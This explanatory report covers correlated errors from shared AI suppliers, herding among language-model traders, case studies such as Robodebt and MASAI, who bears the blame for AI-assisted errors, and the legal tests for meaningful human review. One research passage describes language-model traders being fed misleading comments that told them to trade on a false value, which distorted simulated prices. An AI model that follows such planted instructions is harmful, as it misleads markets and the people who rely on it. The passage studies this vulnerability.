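It is hard to tell how closely UK finance fits the shared-tool column. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank's fourth survey on the subject with the FCA. According to Lewis Silkin, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated as highly material. The three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such suppliers, and the three largest cloud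 and computing providers for 79%.

Two years earlier, the equivalent figures for the top three were 44% for models and 73% for cloud (Lewis Silkin, 2024). Some of the increase may be due to changes in the respondents and the scope of the questions between the surveys.

These figures count relationships with suppliers rather than decisions, so they could overstate how often firms' errors would coincide. Two banks that buy from the same supplier may use different models or give the same model different instructions. The figures could also understate the problem, since two products from different vendors may run on the same underlying model without their customers knowing. Members of the AI consortium convened by the Bank of England thought that shared dependencies could cause failures in several firms at once even where the models differ. They also identified suppliers' updates as a possible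 source of correlated risk.

Firms may be worse at spotting a fault they share with other firms than one of their own. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for systems they developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier, according to Legal 500. If 20 firms accept the same supplier's test results, a fault those tests miss could go unnoticed at all 20.

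A proposal to make checking AI tools more efficient could also increase the risk. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would evaluate and certify an AI supplier once, and regulators could accept the certificate as evidence of basic diligence. Small firms would benefit, because few of them can test a model properly. But the scheme would replace many separate tests, some of them poor, with a single test, and anything it missed would affect every firm that relied on it. Regulators could keep some of the benefits of both approaches by requiring each firm to test the certified tool on a small sample of its own cases.

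The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to understand their dependence on particular suppliers, including any reliance on a single model, and to have fallback options. In the survey, many firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving one.

A single firm can't fix market concentration, so regulators have begun to supervise the suppliers. On 10 July 2026, the UK designated Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as critical third parties. techUK calls this the first time that UK financial regulators have supervised companies outside finance. The designations cover cloud services, but the adoption plan calls for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers", which techUK thinks might eventually bring developers of frontier models under supervision.

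### Would trading agents move together?

When audit firms share a fault, each firm's errors stay in its own files, but in financial markets one firm's decision changes the price that the others see. If many automated traders sell for the same reason, the price falls, which may cause more of them to sell.

The Bank of England has said that it is testing for this. In April, Breeden wrote to the Treasury Committee that the work would focus on "herding", when traders act alike and could deepen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). Her letter was partly a response to the committee's accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened.

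The main test is a simulation that the Bank is running with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes simulated portfolio managers, some following fixed rules and others based on language models, that will allocate money under the same controlled conditions. The researchers want to know how the language-model managers interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS launched the project in June with a description of the method but no results, so the project shows that central banks take herding seriously but provides no evidence yet that agents herd.

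Firms have also given agents little chance to do so. Fewer than 10% of respondents to the October survey expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. In late November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the Bank's warning that volatility could increase as use expands.

There are early results from outside the central banks. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divided each trader's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price in the right direction. The other part is everything else, such as a reaction to recent trends or to the tone of the news. If traders' reactions of this second kind are independent, they cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated,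 some of the movement remains however many traders there are. Its variance across *N* traders is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one trader and ρ is the average correlation between any two. Adding traders shrinks the first term to nothing but does not affect the second. With 20 independent traders, the variance is 5% of a single trader's. If ρ is 0.5, it is 52.5%, and ten times as many traders would bring it down only to about 50%.

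To estimate this correlation, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with varying prices, trends and analysts' opinions. The remaining variance for a very large group of models was 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability were more correlated. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more or less correlated than other pairs, which suggests that a bank can't be sure of getting an independent opinion by buying from a second supplier.

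The size of these effects is less certain than the paper's statistics imply. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model before comparing models. This removes random variation that would affect a single real trade, so the models probably look more alike than their individual decisions would be.

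Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, in which copies of one language model traded alongside random traders. As the copies replaced random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. Traders who all react correctly to good information make a market work better, so correlation is not harmful in itself.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments in each round claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, less often than expected by chance.

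The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so they may partly have been following an instruction. The experiment shows what happens if everyone is fooled at once, but does not estimate how often that would happen. It also included no human traders, who can also believe the same false rumour.

Hansen and Lee (2025) did use human behaviour as a benchmark, and reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own private information than people had, and less on what other traders were doing, although the researchers could induce them to herd.

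The two results are compatible. People in the classic experiments herd by copying one another, and a trader who ignores the crowd avoids that. But agents that never observe each other can still make the same trade if they interpret the same misleading news in the same way. A firm that monitors its agents for copying would miss this. To detect it, the firm would have to compare their decisions with those of agents at other firms, which probably only a regulator or an exchange can see.

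### Robodebt: one faulty rule and a great many debts

Simulations leave out much of what determines harm in practice, including how people respond to wrong decisions about them. Four well-known cases, from welfare, health insurance, cancer screening and driving, show the effects of relying on automation in real use.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Software compared the income people reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software could divide the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from that.

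Entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so averaging income across the year could produce a false debt for someone who had reported their income correctly. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would show him earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he claimed benefits. The agency would then ask him to repay benefits he had been entitled to.

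Officials had used averaging before, but staff had generally looked for better evidence, for instance by asking employers. The new scheme dropped most of that work. The agency went from carrying out about 20,000 such checks a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week at the scheme's peak. The scheme in effect left the review to the people accused of owing money, who had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old.

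In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had calculated this way was not valid. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the total unlawfully claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from around 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$750 million of that and had to repay it.

Robodebt's software, which was not artificial intelligence, did the arithmetic correctly. The relevant *e* is the share of decisions that were legally wrong, which was 100% for debts based only on income averaging. A better algorithm would not have helped under the same rule.

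Better information would not necessarily have helped either, because the people who caught the error had no power to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the approach would probably need new legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The agency accepted those rulings for the people concerned but kept using the method for everyone else. In 2023, a royal commission placed much of the blame on ministers and senior officials.

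### nH Predict: an error rate that nobody outside can see

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the American public health scheme for older people. The insurers that run them decide how long to pay for a patient's care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay. naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing her with past patients.

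In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth. They alleged that the insurer used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that it knew more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool, nH Predict, is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that physicians decide coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let others proceed, including one for breach of contract, without ruling on which account was true.

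Even if 90% of appealed denials were reversed, that is weak evidence of how often the insurer was wrong. The complaint also stated that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The number of wrong denials could be 180, if every wrongly denied patient appealed, or about 90,000, if the appeals were typical. Appeals alone can't show which is closer. The insurer could find out by having independent physicians reassess a random sample of denials without seeing the tool's prediction.

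A similar test applies to the insurer's reply that physicians make the decisions. If they do, their decisions should differ from the prediction reasonably often, for reasons to do with the patient. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If the report is accurate, close agreement between decisions and predictions would reflect the employees' targets as well as the tool's accuracy.

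Other evidence is suggestive at most. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare refused 22.7% of prior authorisation requests for care after a hospital stay in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The insurer also made other changes in those years, and the increase does not by itself show that wrongful refusals became more common.

### MASAI: fewer readings and no more missed cancers

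The most favourable evidence for reliance comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked any suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest.

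Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group without AI, although they made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without it.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure of error is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. In the trial's final results, from 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was appreciably worse, and it showed that it was not.

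The screening programme relied on the software to decide which women needed a second reader, so a wrongly low score could leave a woman without that protection. This reliance was limited, because a radiologist still looked at every image. The time saved on easy mammograms also left the programme with enough readers for two to examine each of the riskiest ones.

The trial is good evidence of how the system performs on average, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in its worst year, because it tested one company's software over about 20 months. If the whole country adopted this system and an update later caused it to underrate a certain kind of tumour, every clinic would lose its second reading of those images at once. A single radiologist would be the only safeguard, and she would be looking at an image marked as low-risk.

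### Partial automation in cars: a task that is hard to do well

Many new cars can steer themselves within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over as soon as the system makes a mistake. Driving this way is close to an experiment in which a person only reviews what an automated system does.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published studies of crash records and insurance claims for cars with and without partial automation. The studies found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The institute's earlier research had found that automatic emergency braking, which many of the same cars have, roughly halves the rate at which they hit the vehicle in front.

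With emergency braking, the driver drives as usual and the system intervenes if she misses something, whereas partial automation does the driving and relies on her to intervene if it misses something. People seem to be much worse at supervising the system than at driving, for the same reasons that reviewers miss errors elsewhere, and a driver may have only seconds to intervene.

Drivers supervising automation sometimes fail to respond to hazards in time. In 2024 the American road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had reviewed several hundred crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. In most of the crashes the regulator analysed, the driver had braked or steered too late or not at all. The regulator linked foreseeable misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes.

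An investigation that starts from crashes can't show whether the system raises or lowers risk overall, because it doesn't count the crashes the system avoided. Manufacturers' figures can instead make the system look safer than it is. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on city streets. If drivers use partial automation only on motorways, a manufacturer can truthfully report one crash per million miles with the system on and three with it off, even if the system has no effect. The institute's studies are more useful because they compared similar cars, but not every owner uses the feature, which makes a small benefit or harm hard to detect.

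### What separated help from harm

| Case | Volume | Person's role | Errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | From about 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week | Little staff checking; recipients had to disprove the debt | One unlawful rule behind every debt based only on averaging | Invalid claims against about 433,000 people, then refunds |
| nH Predict | Not publicly known | Physicians decide, according to the insurer; families dispute this | Known only from a small number of appeals | Litigation |
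| MASAI | About 106,000 women, half with AI support | One radiologist reads every image, two read the riskiest | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 | More cancers found with 44% fewer readings |
| Partial driving automation | Everyday driving, with long periods between failures | Watches constantly and takes over within seconds | Hazards that drivers could have seen in time | No clear reduction in crashes |

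Neither the sophistication of the technology nor the formal presence of a human explains the pattern. Robodebt used simple division, while the systems that steer cars are far more advanced. In all four cases, somebody could in principle correct the machine.

One difference between these cases is whether anyone measured errors without waiting for victims to complain. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers from medical records. People who had the time and knowledge to appeal exposed Robodebt's errors and any errors that nH Predict contributed to.

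A second condition is that the person still does the work and has time to do it properly. The radiologists still read the images, and drivers with automatic emergency braking still drive. Results were worse where the organisation replaced the person's task with watching for rare failures, or left members of the public to do the checking with their own payslips.

Risk also depended on how each organisation used the time it saved. The screening programme concentrated its second readings on the women most likely to have cancer. The Australian agency made many more decisions, which multiplied the effect of a bad rule.

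Finally, the people who learn about an error need the power to correct its cause. The tribunal members who rejected individual debts could not change the method, and the people with that power did not act for more than two years.

Four cases can't prove that these conditions are sufficient, and only MASAI was a randomised trial. Its radiologists also knew they were in a study, so they may have been more alert than they would be after five years of routine use. None of the four tested a system that made lawful, well-measured decisions alone, so they don't refute the delegation view. They do suggest that an audit firm should decide in advance how to use the hours its contract-reading tool saves. Having two auditors read the riskiest contracts would follow the Swedish example. If the firm instead gives each junior twice as many clients, it should expect their detection rates to fall, and it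 should measure by how much before the tool performs badly.

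## Who pays when a supported decision goes wrong?

Elish argues that the person nearest the machine becomes a "crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure even if others had more control over it. Court and disciplinary records allow a rough test of this prediction. It holds up when an operator or reviewer receives the heaviest sanction while people with more control escape, but not when sanctions follow control. The party that pays can also differ from the one that is blamed, since a company may settle a claim while its employee gets a criminal record.

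### The Uber test car

In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. It identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then waited a second before acting because Uber had added a delay to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one.

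The Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber settled privately with relatives of the victim within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

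This is close to what Elish predicted, because Uber controlled almost everything except where the driver was looking. But watching the road was her job, and the Board thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. Prosecutors can also prove a crime much more easily against one person filmed looking down than against the many engineers and managers who made the design choices.

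### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings are the largest group that courts have sanctioned for failing to check AI output. Their mistake is also one of the easiest to catch, because they can look up whether a case exists in the law reports. Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer.

In the leading English ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister instructed by a charitable law centre had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking temporary housing. She denied using AI to prepare the document. The court did not establish where the cases came from, but concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully.

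An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The High Court referred the barrister and the supervising solicitor to their regulators. It thought the threshold for contempt proceedings against the barrister was met, but decided not to start them, partly because it could not use them to examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work.

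The case of the law centre's paralegal is the best evidence against the crumple-zone prediction. She had sent the council an email that dismissed the fake citations as "cosmetic errors", and she appeared to have written it. Internal emails showed that the barrister had drafted it and that the solicitor had told her to send it, changing only "I" to "we" and "me" to "we". The court found that she was not at fault in any way. Without those emails, she might have taken the blame for two people senior to her.

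The ruling also requires anyone who uses AI for legal research to check the results against an authoritative source. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research must check it too, just as they would check a trainee's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to ensure that everyone understands these duties, and the court warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

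The court heard a second case alongside this one, in which a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. Eighteen of the 45 citations did not exist, and one of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The client, who had used the AI tools, apologised. The court held that his mistakes did not excuse the solicitor, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator.

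In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, the Upper Tribunal said that a supervisor who fails to keep fake cases out of a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own. In one of the two matters before the tribunal, a part-time trainee had drafted the document. The tribunal referred the supervising solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, according to Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations And Professional Liability*.

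The tribunal also changed its claim form for judicial review. Lawyers must now confirm that every authority they cite exists, can be found at the citation given and supports the point they cite it for. This is more demanding than a note marked "reviewed", because it specifies what the signer must check.

Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, used AI while defending himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. When the regulator pointed out his false citations, he used AI again to write the explanation, which contained more errors. He argued that he was used to working under supervision and lacked the expertise to verify the output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyer used fake AI cases to defend himself at disciplinary tribunal* (2026). The tribunal still struck him off. He also had a criminal conviction, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lawyer Struck Off In First Disciplinary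 Case On AI Misuse* reports that the AI misconduct alone would have led to the same result.

The best-known count of such cases is a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 worldwide, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. New cases may have become less frequent during 2026. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters. For the UK, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes both confirmed and suspected cases.

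Most people in the American part of the database were representing themselves. Vaquill counted 587 entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a monetary amount, with a median of $3,000. Judges have often linked the size of the penalty to how honest the lawyer was once the problem came to light. A Colorado lawyer made his position worse by falsely blaming an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

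Clients can lose out too, even if they never used the software. Charlotin's collected entries include briefs that courts struck out and a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on non-existent authorities.

Judges have also had to answer for their staff. In October 2026 an American appeal court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case in which the judge's law clerk had used AI to draft an order containing invented material. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the judge's court had called the errors clerical. The appeal court disagreed and cancelled the injunction in the case, so the mistake also harmed the party that had won it.

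### Two firms that paid

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

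The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. No employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so the only other person the airline could blame was the customer, for not checking the answer against another page of the same website. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to believe that page over the chatbot.

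Deloitte's Australian firm had a contract worth about A$440,000 to write a report for the government on an automated system that penalises jobseekers. After the government published the report in 2025, an academic, Chris Rudge, found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed.

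Deloitte controlled the writing and the checking, and it paid. It did not publicly name anyone as responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether it disciplined a partner, a junior employee or nobody. An internal dismissal is the kind of consequence we would expect from Elish's argument, but it would not appear in public records.

### Tesla and the driver who dropped his phone

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

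In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who had already settled with the victims, responsible for the rest, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla had to pay about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. It therefore owed far more than McGee's notional share of about $86 million, even though the jury found him twice as responsible.

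The dispute over the punitive damages is largely about control. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing the company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' side says McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was. If they are right, Tesla influenced the driver's inattention as well as the car's behaviour, so the driver's and Tesla's shares of fault are less separate than they appear from the percentages.

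Tesla may end up paying less. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but disagreed about whether to count only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full $129 million. Counting only Tesla's share would limit punitive damages to about $129 million and reduce the company's total bill to $172 million. The award would stand if the full amount counts, because the limit would then be $387 million.

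In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, with support from Florida, Alabama and Georgia (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

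### Few senior managers, and no known AI case

Since 2016, British financial regulators have been able to penalise senior managers for failing to take reasonable steps. They appear to have published no more than a handful of such penalties. The most relevant case arose from TSB's move to a new computer platform in 2018, which left many of the bank's customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

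He had not made sure that TSB properly assessed whether its supplier was ready to run the platform. No AI was involved, but a manager who buys an AI tool and accepts the supplier's assurances could face the same criticism. His fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's.

Regulators can hold a firm responsible for weak controls when an employee makes a mistake, as a trading case shows. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The system blocked part of the order and displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling. About $1.4 billion of shares were sold before he cancelled the order. In 2024 the two UK financial regulators fined the firm about £62 million for weak controls and announced no penalty against the trader.

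No British regulator appears to have penalised a senior manager or an auditor over an AI tool by late 2026. The audit regulator, the FRC, has both the power and the willingness to impose such penalties. After the construction company Carillion collapsed, it fined KPMG about £21 million and the lead audit partner £350,000 for failures unrelated to AI.

The absence of cases has several possible explanations. Firms may be using the tools carefully, or mainly for low-risk work. Investigations take years, so any case involving a tool introduced in 2024 might not be public yet. Regulators may also record an AI failure simply as a failure to gather evidence. And firms may not notice the errors, since the FRC found in 2025 that the largest audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality.

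### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

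Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. A doctor concerned only about the jury would therefore have a reason to follow advice to give standard care, but no clear reason to reject advice to give non-standard care.

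*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that no AI was used, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
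|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who disagreed with a correct AI fared clearly worse than those with no AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave radiologists little protection, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

These results give a rational reviewer a reason to act on whatever the machine flags. Suppose a radiologist normally orders another scan if she thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a bleed. If a flag raises her chance of losing a lawsuit over a miss from 56.3% to 72.9%, and that is her only concern, she should order the scan once the chance of a bleed reaches 7.7%, even before she counts the flag as evidence about the patient. Her patients would get more unnecessary scans, for which she is unlikely to be sued. She would still have good reason to search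 images the AI had not flagged, because half of the jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI had also missed.

The participants read short summaries and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. Most real claims also never reach a jury. The participants knew that the patient had come to harm, so the experiments do not show what happens to doctors whose decisions turn out well. Tacconelli and colleagues ran a randomised trial across several countries because it was unclear whether the American pattern would hold where court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability.

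### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

| Case | Who had most control | Who paid or faced a sanction | Who did not | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car | Uber, though the driver could have watched the road | Driver convicted; Uber settled | Uber faced no criminal charge | Closed |
| *Ayinde* | Barrister and supervising solicitor | Both referred to regulators; barrister and law centre paid costs | Paralegal | Court proceedings over |
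| Air Canada | The airline | The airline | Customer | Decided in 2024 |
| Deloitte Australia | The firm | The firm, by partial refund | No individual named | Refund agreed in 2025 |
| Tesla | Shared by driver and manufacturer | Both | – | Under appeal |
| TSB | The bank and its supplier | The bank and one senior manager | Junior staff | Closed |
| Citigroup | The firm, though the trader could have read the warnings | The firm | Trader | Closed |

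Only the Uber case fits the crumple-zone prediction well, and even there the company paid compensation. Who appears in the third column depends heavily on which forum hears the case. Courts can sanction the lawyers who appear before them but have no such power over the company that made the chatbot, so no chatbot developer appears in that column. A small-claims tribunal considers only the defendant the customer chose to sue, usually the one with money. Regulators can discipline the firms and people they supervise.

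These cases became known because somebody was harmed, found out and complained, and because the dispute ended in public. WSHB, an American law firm writing from the defence side, describes the Benavides verdict as the first to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in California and had settled another case privately in 2024. The verdict attracted attention partly because it was unusual, so it is weak evidence of how such claims normally end.

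Public cases could be misleading about who bears the consequences of an error. Suppose AI tools contribute to 1,000 serious errors. In 950 of them, the firm quietly compensates the customer and disciplines the reviewer. The other 50 go to court, where the firm has to pay in 40. Someone who read only the judgments would conclude that firms bear the consequences 80% of the time, and would not learn about the 950 disciplined reviewers.

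The database of invented citations is larger but has the same weakness. It covers decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so nobody can use it to calculate how often lawyers file fake cases or how many go unnoticed. It can show how courts treat lawyers who are caught. The British rulings are good evidence that judges will look beyond the most junior person, at least where emails survive to show who did what.

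Professional insurers could provide a better sample, because their files include claims that settled without publicity. Researchers would need to know who used the tool, who reviewed its output and what happened to each of them afterwards. Insurers may not record what happened to these people, so researchers would also have to ask the firms, which have little reason to tell them.

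## What separates real control from a signature?

Even complete insurance files would show only who reviewed a tool's output, not whether that person could have changed it. All four views depend on the second fact. Regulators need it to justify holding a named person to account, and critics need it to show that the person is accountable only on paper. On the liability view, it affects how a court should divide fault between provider and deployer. Supporters of delegation need it to judge whether the review they want to drop does any good.

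### The legal tests

Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, would be easy to avoid if an employee only had to click "confirm". Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that human involvement has to be meaningful, so a reviewer who approves every score does not exempt a decision from Article 22. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the review falls short, the organisation may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents.

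Token human review can lead to a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, whose software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). The authority accepted that Uber could have people review such decisions, but held that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's was not, as Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports. Uber has appealed.

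The UK has kept a similar test but relaxed the consequences of failing it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided they inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister decide by regulation whether the human involvement in particular kinds of case counts.

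The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official clicked "confirm" without reading anything, the decision would not count as entirely automated, because the official had the opportunity to reject it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted the general test more strictly in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data behind the decision. The organisation has to meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and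 should record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and occasional spot checks are not enough. The consultation closed in May, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The rule on spot checks applies to a lender that lets its tool decide 5,000 loan applications a week and has an officer check 200 of them. The ICO considers those decisions solely automated, however carefully the officer checks the sample. A UK lender can still work this way if it tells applicants that software made the decision and gives them a way to challenge it. This is better than a token review because applicants at least know how the decision was made. Many employers seem to have avoided this disclosure. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that they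 described their recruitment tools as decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful involvement.

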